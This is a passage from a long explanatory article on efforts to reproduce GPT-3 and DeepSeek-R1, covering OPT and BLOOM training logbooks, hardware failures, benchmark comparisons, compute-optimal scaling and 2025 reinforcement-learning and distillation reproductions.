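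This is a useful rule for choosing a restart point, but it doesn't explain why the model became unstable. OPT's high peak learning rate may have contributed. However, Zhang told the workshop that the team's 66-billion-parameter version was even less stable than the large one. Its peak rate was 0.00008, a third lower, so a lower rate alone did not guarantee stability.

Early in the run the team also tightened gradient clipping, which limits the overall size of the gradient:

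clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, limit / size of gradient)

The GPT-3 paper set a gradient limit of 1.0, which shrinks a gradient of size 3 to a third of its size. The team lowered the limit to 0.3, which shrinks the same gradient to a tenth. Gradients smaller than 0.3 remain unchanged, so the lower limit mainly weakens the unusually large steps that could destabilize training.

Other changes made mid-run had mixed results. The engineers tried plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser that does not adapt its steps to each weight, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back to the previous optimiser. Resetting the scale factor ended some divergences but not others. A newer version of Megatron-LM slowed the growth of the network's outputs and sped up training.

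Asked about number formats at the workshop, Zhang called the team's failure to use bfloat16 an oversight. BigScience later used the format for BLOOM. But the choice was harder in late 2021 than it looks in hindsight. According to BigScience's notes from early 2022, the current release of PyTorch could not exchange bfloat16 numbers between GPUs, so the engineers had to use a version still being tested. A team using bfloat16 today could ignore much of what Meta's engineers learned about loss scaling.

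### Broken machines

Hardware failures interrupted training at least as much as mathematical problems did. Over two months, Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts due to hardware failures and more than 100 servers taken out of use. Each time, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty server, removed it and continued from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that there were more than 70 automatic restarts, by subtracting the 35 manual restarts from the more than 100 servers removed and assuming that the software handled the rest by itself.

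Together, these come to almost two restarts a day. A100 servers usually hold eight GPUs, so the 992 GPUs in use would have filled 124 servers, and the team replaced nearly that many. The other 32 of its 1,024 GPUs would make four spare servers, the same number BigScience kept in reserve.

*Infrastructure and platforms for training* quotes some logbook entries. In one, an engineer notes "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", where a node is a server and 12.52a is a label for one stretch of run 12. Other entries record a failure after about 1,950 steps, the need to swap out server 68, and the replacement of servers 1 and 39 through the cloud provider's website. In an online discussion that nharada started, a reader picked out an entry about the cloud company, which had "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to add spare servers.

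The engineers were also under pressure to keep the machines busy. In one log entry, they wrote, "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." If that figure covers all 1,024 GPUs, each cost about $2.44 an hour. This pressure helps explain why the team made changes mid-run instead of stopping to test them one at a time.

### Thirty-four days of work in nine weeks

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much time the interruptions cost. Meta put the computation at 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP and the speed at up to 147 trillion operations a second for each GPU:

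4.3 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 147 trillion) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 34 days

With all 1,024 GPUs, training would take 33 days, as the team had planned. The formula used earlier for GPT-3 gives only 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for a model of this size trained on 300 billion tokens. The extra third of compute probably comes from the same memory-saving technique that EleutherAI used.

Training ended on 6 January 2022 and lasted 63 days, counting the first and last. The 34 days are 54% of that. Zhang has also given the length as 56 days, which would make the share 61%. The shorter figure may exclude a week spent on run 11, since the final model came from run 12.

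The GPUs were also working for some of the remaining time. Whenever the engineers returned to a checkpoint, they threw away the training done since then, and the GPUs had done some of that training at full speed. The speed of 147 trillion operations was also the best that the team achieved, so the average must have been lower and the necessary time longer than 34 days.

### BLOOM's chronicle

While its model was training, BigScience (2022) posted public links to a page of live measurements, intermediate versions of the model and an address for questions. The software uploaded its logs every hour. According to the engineers' notes, training started at 11:42 a.m. Pacific time on 11 March 2022. The first pass through the data ended on 28 June, after 109 days. BigScience still had computing time left, so it continued training, and on 4 July it moved the run to half as many servers.

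The notes also contain enough numbers to repeat the estimate for OPT. By 28 June the model had processed 325 billion tokens. At full size, a batch had 4.19 million tokens and took about 105 seconds:

325 billion ÷ 4.19 million × 105 seconds ≈ 8.1 million seconds ≈ 94 days

That is 86% of the 109 days, compared with 54% to 61% for OPT. BLOOM's GPUs were no slower than Meta's, each sustaining 156 trillion operations a second according to GENCI, the French computing agency. They also failed less often. Le Scao and colleagues report one or two GPU failures a week among 384 GPUs. Meta had about 12 restarts a week because of hardware, equivalent to between four and five a week on a cluster of BLOOM's size.

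Better hardware only partly explains the difference. BigScience had already gone through its worst instabilities in trials with a 104-billion-parameter model, so its final run started from a better configuration and in a safer number format. The comparison includes the failures in Meta's three months but leaves out BigScience's trials.

BLOOM's notes are particularly good on decisions that depended on the hardware. Following OpenAI's practice, the engineers planned to start with small batches of about 32,000 tokens and enlarge them gradually. But their pipeline parallelism spread the model's layers over 12 groups of GPUs, and such small batches left most of the groups idle. Each GPU ran at only 8 trillion operations a second. Starting with batches 12 times larger raised that to 73 trillion, so the engineers dropped OpenAI's starting size, which suited OpenAI's computers better than theirs.

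Another entry followed an overnight crash that destroyed several hours of work. The engineers were saving a checkpoint every 250 steps, which would take about eight hours once the batches reached full size. A crash just before a save would then waste nearly all of that time on 384 GPUs. They concluded that saving every four hours was probably a reasonable compromise, although each full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes and they would have to delete old ones often.

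The program sometimes froze when it ran on more than 40 servers. The engineers fixed this with a debugging option that makes the software wait for each GPU operation to finish, though they never fully explained the fix. In theory the option should have slowed training severely, but it had almost no effect on speed.

### What a reader can learn from a diary

Papers usually present the configuration that finally worked. These diaries add the abandoned configurations, the warning signs and the routine for restarting a failed run. Nharada called the tricks in Meta's logbook "the true secret sauce". Very little of what the diaries record is strictly tacit, because the engineers had no trouble writing it down once they decided to keep a log. Most of it is what Collins described as concealed or left out.

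Diaries are much weaker evidence about which tricks mattered. Between the first trials and the end of run 12, Meta's team changed the clipping limit, the learning rate, the activation function, the treatment of word order and the version of Megatron-LM. Nobody repeated the run with one of these changes left out, which would have taken another month on a thousand GPUs. Zhang said that the team had no formal process for experiments and made most decisions by debate, so a reader can copy those decisions more easily than learn the judgment behind them.

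Some of the most useful explanations also came from conversation. According to Teague's minutes, Zhang mentioned the oversight about bfloat16 when answering questions rather than in the talk itself. Zhang continued to speak about her work to other researchers, for instance in a university seminar announced in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023). Someone who followed the project closely would therefore have had more information than the documents provided, though still much less than the laser builders who visited each other's laboratories.

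### Reuse of the diaries and later records

Meta AI hoped that the logbook would help newcomers to the field. The clearest sign that it did comes from Bloomberg, the financial data company. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg trained on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial documents. The paper discusses how Meta's team lowered the learning rate to recover from instability. Bloomberg's team based their model's design on BLOOM and published their own training chronicle.

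But Wu and colleagues credit the code from the BLOOM project, rather than any diary, with showing that a moderately sized team could produce a competitive model. Code is easier to reuse because people can run it without understanding every decision in it. So we can't tell from the Bloomberg case how much the diaries alone would have helped the team.

By February 2024, ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a page by Stas Bekman and Sam Foreman, listed six public training logs. They cover OPT, BLOOM, BloombergGPT, BigScience's earlier trials, the Chinese model GLM-130B, and IDEFICS, a Hugging Face model that processes images as well as text. Bekman and Foreman recommend such logs as one of the best ways to learn about instabilities and choosing hyperparameters. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* uses OPT's logbook to teach students why they should test code before an expensive run,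 watch it continuously and write down the reason for every change.

Engineers were still citing the old records in 2026. In June, a talk posted on sam.onl (2026) about AuroraGPT, a family of models trained on the Aurora supercomputer, referred to the failures recorded for OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B. In August, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) turned lessons from its own training runs into a course. According to its slides, preparing more than 2 trillion tokens of text is a major computing job in itself, and the storage system limits its speed more than the tokenizer does. The tokenizer must be chosen at the start, because changing it later makes all the prepared data useless. These citations show that people read the records, but not that their next training runs went better as a result.

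Companies have also published more of the tools themselves. Imbue, an AI company, described how it set up the computers for a 70-billion-parameter model and released its scripts. Early on, the clocks on new servers were so far off that the servers rejected the security certificates of sites that hosted software they needed. With a script that checks for such a fault, the next team doesn't have to recognise it themselves.

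Marin, a project that develops language models in public, has gone further by posting reports on individual problems with the measurements attached. In *Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, its developers investigated a model whose loss began to rise late in training, when the learning rate was already low. They found that the gradient of the last layer, which gives each possible next token a score, had exploded well before the loss went up. They then added z-loss, a small penalty that keeps those scores from drifting:

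penalty = 0.0001 × (log *Z*)²

Here *Z* is the sum of *e*^score over all possible tokens. The rise did not occur in a short test with the penalty, and a longer run confirmed the fix. The developers could compare otherwise similar runs with and without the penalty, so the evidence for this remedy is much stronger than the evidence for most of the changes in OPT's logbook.

Marin's larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was harder to repair. Its loss had jumped several times and settled back, but after one spike it stayed above its previous level. Marin's developers recognised the danger at once from other people's experience ("Everyone has told us this is Bad News"), but they had to find a fix themselves. They went back and skipped the step at which the spike occurred, then tried a different optimiser, Muon, which looked promising until the same thing happened a little later.

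## Benchmark comparisons of the open models with GPT-3

In their developers' tests, GPT-NeoX-20B performed about as well as expected for a GPT-3 model of its size, and OPT-175B came close to the full GPT-3. BLOOM is harder to compare with GPT-3 because it is multilingual and most of the tests are in English. Later models outperformed GPT-3 with less than a tenth of its 175 billion parameters.

### The builders' own results

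EleutherAI compared GPT-NeoX-20B with the models OpenAI sold through its API, the paid service that lets outsiders send text to a model. It tested them zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt, because it could not afford to test GPT-3 with five examples as well. Black and colleagues report these scores, among others:

| Test | Curie | GPT-NeoX-20B | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 69.3% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
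| HellaSwag | 50.5% | 53.5% | 59.2% |
| WinoGrande (what a word in a sentence refers to) | 64.9% | 66.1% | 69.9% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 91.8% | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| ARC Easy (school science exams) | 68.2% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| ARC Challenge (harder questions of the same kind) | 33.4% | 38.0% | 43.5% |
| TriviaQA | 19.6% | 25.9% | 40.9% |
| Two-digit addition | 2.5% | 57.0% | 76.9% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 7.6% | 68.0% | 58.0% |

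If Gao's size estimates are right, Curie has 6.7 billion parameters and Davinci 175 billion. On a logarithmic scale, 20 billion is 34% of the way from one to the other. On the seven language tests in the table, the scores of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B are on average 38% of the way from Curie's to Davinci's. It therefore did about as well as a 20-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have, although it trained on more text (472 billion tokens against 300 billion). It was much better at arithmetic than its size would suggest, and Black and colleagues suspect that this is because the Pile contains equations.

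Zhang and colleagues at Meta tested OPT on 16 tasks, copying the prompts and test setup of the GPT-3 paper as closely as they could. They left MultiRC and WiC out of the average because MultiRC consistently favoured GPT-3 and WiC favoured OPT. On the other 14 tasks, OPT's average zero-shot score follows GPT-3's across model sizes. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the 16 tasks and fell short on three, though the paper names only two of those, ARC Challenge and MultiRC. Both model families gave erratic results on the remaining three. One of these, CB, has only 56 questions, so a few lucky guesses can move a score by several points.

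The paper is less clear about results for prompts with worked examples. According to its text, the two families perform similarly on average, but according to the caption of the corresponding chart, OPT performs worse.

BigScience mostly compared BLOOM with OPT. On a set of English language-understanding tasks, BLOOM generally scored lower than OPT when given no examples and matched or beat it when given one. This is weak evidence, since the average score across prompts was close to chance on most of these tasks. BLOOM can be compared directly with GPT-3 on translation, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Given one example, BLOOM scored 34.2 from English to French and 35.4 from French to English. Brown and colleagues had reported 28.3 and 33.7 for GPT-3. BLOOM's figures come from one of its better prompts, so its real lead may be smaller.

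### Stanford's HELM evaluation

Groups that build models choose their own tests, and two groups rarely choose the same ones. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) set out to fix this by evaluating 30 models from 12 organisations. The average model previously had results on only 18% of HELM's 16 core tasks, and HELM raised this to 96%.

Every model received the same prompts, usually with five worked examples, and answered up to 1,000 questions per task. The team repeated each test with three different sets of examples. It ranked the models by how often each one beat another model on a task. The commercial services cost $38,001 to test, and the open models took about 19,500 GPU-hours.

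OPT-175B was the most accurate open model overall. BLOOM also finished in the top ten, but near the bottom of it. Le Scao and colleagues read the same results as placing BLOOM roughly level with the original Davinci and behind OPT. By that reading, OPT did at least as well as the GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling. Individual tasks varied a good deal:

- **Summarising news articles.** On one of the two sets of articles, OPT scored 15.6 for overlap with human summaries, second only to Nvidia and Microsoft's 530-billion-parameter model with 17.9. No other model scored above 14.
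- **Judging film reviews.** OPT, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B all classified about 95% of reviews correctly as positive or negative.
- **Detecting toxic comments.** BLOOM reached about 61%. OPT got 50.2% and Davinci no more than 53.2%, where guessing would get 50%.
- **Reasoning puzzles in plain language.** OPT got 29.4%, against 65.1% for text-davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model.

HELM's tests were all in English, and Liang and colleagues attribute BLOOM's generally weak results to its multilingual training. BLOOM did better than OPT at summarising in several languages, so its overall rank in HELM probably understates what BigScience achieved.

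### Which GPT-3, and which prompt

The best model in HELM was text-davinci-002, which won more than 90% of its comparisons with other models. But OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions, and the GPT-3 paper describes only a base model. The difference in performance between text-davinci-002 and OPT is therefore poor evidence of how well Meta reproduced the model in the paper.

Even the original Davinci may have differed from the model in the GPT-3 paper. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published MultiRC score with Davinci, probably because their method differed from OpenAI's. When OPT beat Davinci at recognising hate speech, they suggested that OpenAI might have added safety controls to the product. Outsiders can no longer check, because OpenAI withdrew Davinci in January 2024.

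The form of the question can matter more than the choice of model. There are three common ways to find out which of HellaSwag's endings a model prefers:

1. Show the model each ending separately and pick the one to which it gives the highest probability. OPT-175B then scores 79.1%.
2. Do the same, but adjust for how probable each ending is on its own. OPT's score falls to 54.8%.
3. List all the endings with letters, as in a school exam, and ask for a letter. OPT gets 30.2%, barely better than guessing.

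Brown and colleagues used separate scoring of this general kind and reported 78.9% for GPT-3, almost the same as OPT's best score. A tester who scored OPT with the third method and compared the result with this published figure would conclude that Meta had failed completely.

Even when every model is evaluated with the same method, the comparison depends on which method is used. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, OPT and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic score within three points of each other under the first two methods, but Anthropic's model leads by almost 39 points under the third. Prompt wording also affects the comparison. On a question-answering task, one prompt gave Anthropic's model 67.3% but cut BLOOM's score from around 60% to 8.5%.

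EleutherAI's results also include two different HellaSwag scores for Davinci, 59.2% in the table above and 78.1% in an earlier measurement by Gao with the same software. The difference probably comes from a correction for length, which the software can include or leave out when it reports scores. Without it, longer endings get lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, found that developers still often produced their scores on MMLU, a widely used exam in 57 subjects, in ways that made them hard to compare.

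### Explanations for the shortfall

In February 2023 Jingfeng Yang published an essay, *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* He defined failure as not matching the scores in the GPT-3 paper with a model of similar or larger size. By this standard he counted PaLM, Google's unreleased 540-billion-parameter model, as a success and OPT and BLOOM as failures "to some extent".

That verdict looks too harsh for OPT, given its results in HELM. Yang also relied partly on users' experience of OpenAI's newer models, which had been trained further. But he was right that Meta had matched GPT-3 on only some of the tasks in OpenAI's paper. He gave three kinds of explanation for the shortfall.

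**Data quality.** Unlike Meta and BigScience, OpenAI and Google had used a classifier to remove poor web pages. Yang also blamed duplicates left in OPT's training text and too much academic material in BLOOM's. The DataComp-LM project's 2024 results support the point about filtering. The project trained many models with the same code and computing budget, changing only the text, and found that filtering with a classifier made a large difference. The evidence against duplicates is weaker. Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile without removing its duplicates and saw no sign of harm.

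Yang suggested that OPT suffered from float16 and its many mid-run changes, and BLOOM from an extra normalisation step that BigScience had added as a precaution. If unstable training were the main cause of the models' weak results, BLOOM should have done better than OPT, because its loss spiked only once and recovered quickly. Yet it finished behind OPT in HELM. The models' training languages differed, which complicates the comparison, but there is little sign that OPT's training problems did lasting damage. Yang also listed constant batch sizes as a possible weakness of both models, but BLOOM's engineers increased its batch size during training.

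**Too few tokens.** Yang's own figures rule this out as an explanation for falling behind GPT-3:

| Model | Tokens in the collection | Tokens processed in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 300 billion |
| OPT-175B | 180 billion | 300 billion |
| BLOOM | 341 billion | 366 billion |
| PaLM | 780 billion | 770 billion |

OPT and BLOOM were trained on at least as many tokens as GPT-3, although OPT had to repeat some of its text. All three models had too little training text for their size, which made them weaker than they could have been.

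### Chinchilla and LLaMA

DeepMind demonstrated this in March 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as it trains on more text. For GPT-3 the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, so the model had much more to gain from extra text than from extra parameters.

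The study also estimated the best use of a fixed computing budget. *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, an online essay, simplifies one version of the result to *N* = 0.1 × √*C* and *D* = 1.7 × √*C*, where *C* is the training compute in FLOP. For GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives:

*N* ≈ 56 billion parameters, *D* ≈ 950 billion tokens

Another estimate in the same essay is about 22 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Under both estimates, the best model would be less than a third of GPT-3's size and train on at least three times as much text. To test the idea, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, which was four times larger than Chinchilla and had used about the same compute.

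The result came too late to shape the original training plans for OPT, which Meta had finished in January, or BLOOM, whose final run was already under way. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens to the training of its larger models, an increase of about 7%.

In February 2023, two weeks after Yang's essay, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models trained entirely on publicly available text. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter version on a trillion tokens, using about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. It beat GPT-3's published scores on HellaSwag (79.2% to 78.9%), ARC Challenge (52.7% to 51.4%) and MMLU (46.9% to 43.9%). GPT-3 scored about a point higher on two other tests.

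DeepMind's formula predicts nearly this outcome, with a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 2.02 for LLaMA-13B. The extra text therefore accounts for most of LLaMA's success, and better data may account for the rest. LLaMA's developers had filtered their web pages with a classifier, as Yang recommended, but they changed too many things at once for these scores to show how much the filter helped.

### Fully open models that exceed GPT-3

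Meta did not release LLaMA's training data. Other groups have since passed GPT-3 with models whose data, code and weights are all public:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 44% |
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 47% |
| DataComp-LM's 7B model (2024) | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 64% |
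| OLMo 2 7B (2024) | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 64% |

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built OLMo 2 and then released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The 20-point lead on MMLU is too large to dismiss, though it probably exaggerates the progress somewhat, since newer training data contains more text that resembles exam questions, and perhaps some of the questions themselves.

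A current Nvidia H100 GPU can sustain roughly 400 trillion operations a second in training. At that speed, training the two 7-billion-parameter models would take about 76,000 and 125,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for R1, the final training runs would cost about $150,000 and $250,000, excluding staff, failed runs and data preparation.

### Whether 175 billion parameters was the right target

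Researchers had good reasons to copy GPT-3's size in 2020. Nobody outside OpenAI had a tested alternative, and the best research then available recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. With a model of the same size, researchers could also reuse GPT-3's published settings and check their results against its published scores. Some also wanted to study how very large models behave, which required a model of that size.

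Reproducing GPT-3 itself was the wrong goal for anyone who mainly wanted its abilities, and the choice hurt EleutherAI the most, because it never got the hardware to do so. LLaMA-13B took only about 37% more compute than GPT-NeoX-20B, so EleutherAI's 96 donated GPUs could have trained a similar model in about three and a half months. The training would have required more text than the Pile contained, or several passes through it. In 2021 the volunteers mainly lacked the knowledge that a small model trained on enough text would be sufficient. They could not have learned this from the GPT-3 paper, because OpenAI had trained all eight of its models on the same 300 billion tokens.

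## Case reports of reasoning-model training reproduced in 2025

OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, but it published no paper on the method and hid most of o1's reasoning, so outsiders had no description to follow and no complete examples to imitate. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests, showed its reasoning and came with a paper. Within five days, two university groups had announced small reproductions of R1's training.

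### Guesses about o1's training

*O1 Replication Journey* (2024) is a public record of one attempt to work out OpenAI's method, from the day o1 was announced to 8 October. Qin, Li and colleagues did not expect to match o1. They guessed that it had learned from complete searches for a solution, including wrong turns and corrections, and not just from tidy worked answers.

To produce the training examples, the researchers had a program explore a tree of possible solution steps and trained a model to judge each step. They then joined failed and successful branches into one long text and had a language model explain what had gone wrong. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, models trained on 327 of these examples scored about 8 percentage points higher than models trained on conventional solutions.

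Qin and colleagues believed they had decoded the most crucial part of o1, but they could not check. DeepSeek later found that a model could learn to backtrack and correct itself without constructed examples, so Qin and colleagues' tree search was unnecessary, whether or not OpenAI had used something like it.

The same team soon found an easier way to get good scores. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) sent hard mathematics problems to o1, collected tens of thousands of long answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to imitate them. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 21 for its o1-mini. The team had roughly matched o1-preview on this test by distillation alone. Huang and colleagues warned that other groups claiming to have replicated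 o1 were often using the same shortcut without disclosing it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over OpenAI's outputs

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeek-R1* compares it with the December 2024 version of o1, using OpenAI's published scores because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
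| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 is a rival to o1 but not a rebuild in the sense used so far, because DeepSeek had no description of OpenAI's method. DeepSeek did know that such a model was possible, and Collins thought this kind of knowledge was a large part of what laser builders learned from a poor description. DeepSeek also had relevant experience, having published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, months before OpenAI announced o1.

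In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek using the outputs of OpenAI's models for training. If so, some of R1's ability comes from distillation, and the DeepSeek paper omits part of the training method.

In the expanded version of its paper, DeepSeek states that it trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pretraining. This denial concerns the base model, whereas R1's later training also reused examples that DeepSeek had prepared for fine-tuning V3.

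The outside reproductions provide some indirect evidence. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models within days of o1's announcement, too early to have learned much from o1, and reinforcement learning greatly improved their reasoning scores too. So the method works without o1's outputs, but this doesn't show whether DeepSeek used them. OpenAI repeated its accusation in a memo to a US congressional committee in February 2026. To settle the matter, outsiders would need DeepSeek's training data or OpenAI's records of who had used its models.

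### Reproductions of the reinforcement learning

**TinyZero** came first; Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) date the project to 24 January, four days after R1's release. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25, for example, a player can reach 49 with 25 + 4 × 6. A short program can check any answer, so the puzzle suits reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The project's script for the 3-billion-parameter model needs only two GPUs.

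TinyZero, a project led by Jiayi Pan at Berkeley, is a small-scale reproduction of DeepSeek's R1-Zero that learned one kind of puzzle. Pan wrote that the team had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that they had reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot for $30, and compared this with the $6 million DeepSeek was said to have spent. The two costs aren't comparable, because the $6 million was DeepSeek's figure for training the base model, and Pan's team had downloaded theirs for free. DeepSeek put the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at $202,000, almost 7,000 times as much as TinyZero's, and the resulting model could solve competition mathematics and write programs.

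**SimpleRL** followed a day later, from a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset. They rewarded correct final answers and gave the model no examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 33.3% (from 5 problems to 10), and its average over five mathematics tests rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. When they trained the same model to imitate written solutions to the same problems, its average fell from 30.2% to 26.5%.

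Zeng and colleagues published this report five days after R1's release, but they explain that they had finished many of the experiments, and had independently arrived at a similar method, before they saw DeepSeek's paper. They also note that Moonshot, another Chinese company, had used an equally simple approach for its Kimi k1.5 model. Several teams had evidently reached the central idea at about the same time, so the work that followed the R1 paper cannot all be credited to it.

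The Hong Kong group later reported the hardware it used for an extended version of the project. According to *simpleRL reason*, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples took 16 H100 GPUs about 15 hours, and a 32-billion-parameter model took 64 GPUs a day and a half. At $2 per GPU-hour, these runs would cost about $480 and $4,600.

**Open-Reasoner-Zero**, from the Chinese company StepFun, allows the fairest comparison with DeepSeek. It started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model on which DeepSeek had also tried its method. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of the reproductions, list these results for models that began from that base and learned by reinforcement learning alone:

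| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own run | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1% | 92.2% |

StepFun had therefore matched DeepSeek's result at this size. It trained on 129,000 problems for 1,100 steps, then focused on 13,000 that were still hard for the model. More than half of the problems came mainly from a collection that Hugging Face released on 10 February, so StepFun must have completed this version at least three weeks after R1's release. The survey does not give StepFun's hardware or cost.

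StepFun also found by experiment a setting that DeepSeek had not yet published, just as the Go programmers had found their exploration constant. StepFun used PPO instead of GRPO, and its training was stable when the coefficient λ was 1. DeepSeek later gave the same value in its expanded paper and reported that the default of 0.95 had held back its own PPO runs.

By the time of the survey, some teams had gone further. ByteDance's DAPO reached 50% on the AIME from the same base model, and the company's VAPO reached 60.4%.

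### Hugging Face's attempt at the whole pipeline

Hugging Face's Open R1 project set out to reproduce all of R1's training and publish every part of it. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025) reported the project on 28 January, eight days after R1's release. Elie Bakouch, one of its engineers, complained in TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) that DeepSeek had released no dataset, experiment details or intermediate models. In the comments on Hugging Face's launch post, *Open-R1*, readers took it for an announcement of success, and one of its authors replied that it was "not a claim that we’ve reproduced R1 yet".

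The project's page, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), divides the work into three steps:

1. Reproduce DeepSeek's smaller distilled models by collecting solutions from R1 and training other models on them.
2. Reproduce the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which would probably require large new sets of problems.
3. Go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several stages of training, as DeepSeek did for R1.

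Hugging Face completed step 1 on 26 May, 126 days after R1's release. It trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 checked solutions from R1, using a recipe written for a single server with eight H100s. The table compares the result with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, as Hugging Face measured both:

| Test | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7% | 51.3% |
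| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 39.4% | 37.4% |

DeepSeek had reported 55.5% on the AIME for its own model, which would put it ahead. The test has only 30 problems and scores vary between attempts, so evaluators average the model's scores over many attempts at each problem.

Hugging Face's project, the most prominent to promise a full reproduction, has listed only step 1 as complete, and that step relied on R1 itself. The team also tried reinforcement learning. Its April 2025 log of experiments, *R1-Zero-like training for math*, compares runs on a whole collection of mathematics problems with runs on only the medium or hard ones. Each run covered about 25,000 problems.

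### Distillation from a finished reasoning model

News reports often treated distilled models as further cheap reproductions of R1 or o1. Sky-T1, from another Berkeley group, appeared ten days before R1 and was trained on solutions generated by QwQ, an Alibaba reasoning model. Its developers said training cost under $450. Several later projects used R1 as the teacher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the most surprising thing about R1 was that it took only about 800,000 examples to turn other models into reasoners (quoted in Willison, 2025).

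In distillation, a student model is trained to raise the probability of every token in a teacher model's solutions, the same procedure that trains a base model on ordinary text. The student does not have to discover how to solve the problems, and its builders do not have to know how the teacher learned to solve them. The builders need access to a finished reasoning model, but they could do the same work if DeepSeek had never published a paper. Distillation is therefore an effective way to copy an ability, but it provides no evidence that the description of R1 was sufficient to rebuild it.

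It does work with surprisingly little data. These models all have 32 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5 and learned from R1's solutions:

| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6% |

s1 chose its 1,000 questions from 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Light-R1 kept only problems that an existing model often got wrong, then trained again on about 3,000 of the hardest. Light-R1 equalled DeepSeek's score with a tenth of the examples, so the choice of problems evidently matters as well as the number. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek started from the plain base model, while the others used a version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and because a quarter of DeepSeek's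 examples were not reasoning tasks.

Distilled models also did better than models of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model DeepSeek trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. A group that only wanted a good small model had little reason to repeat the harder procedure of reinforcement learning.

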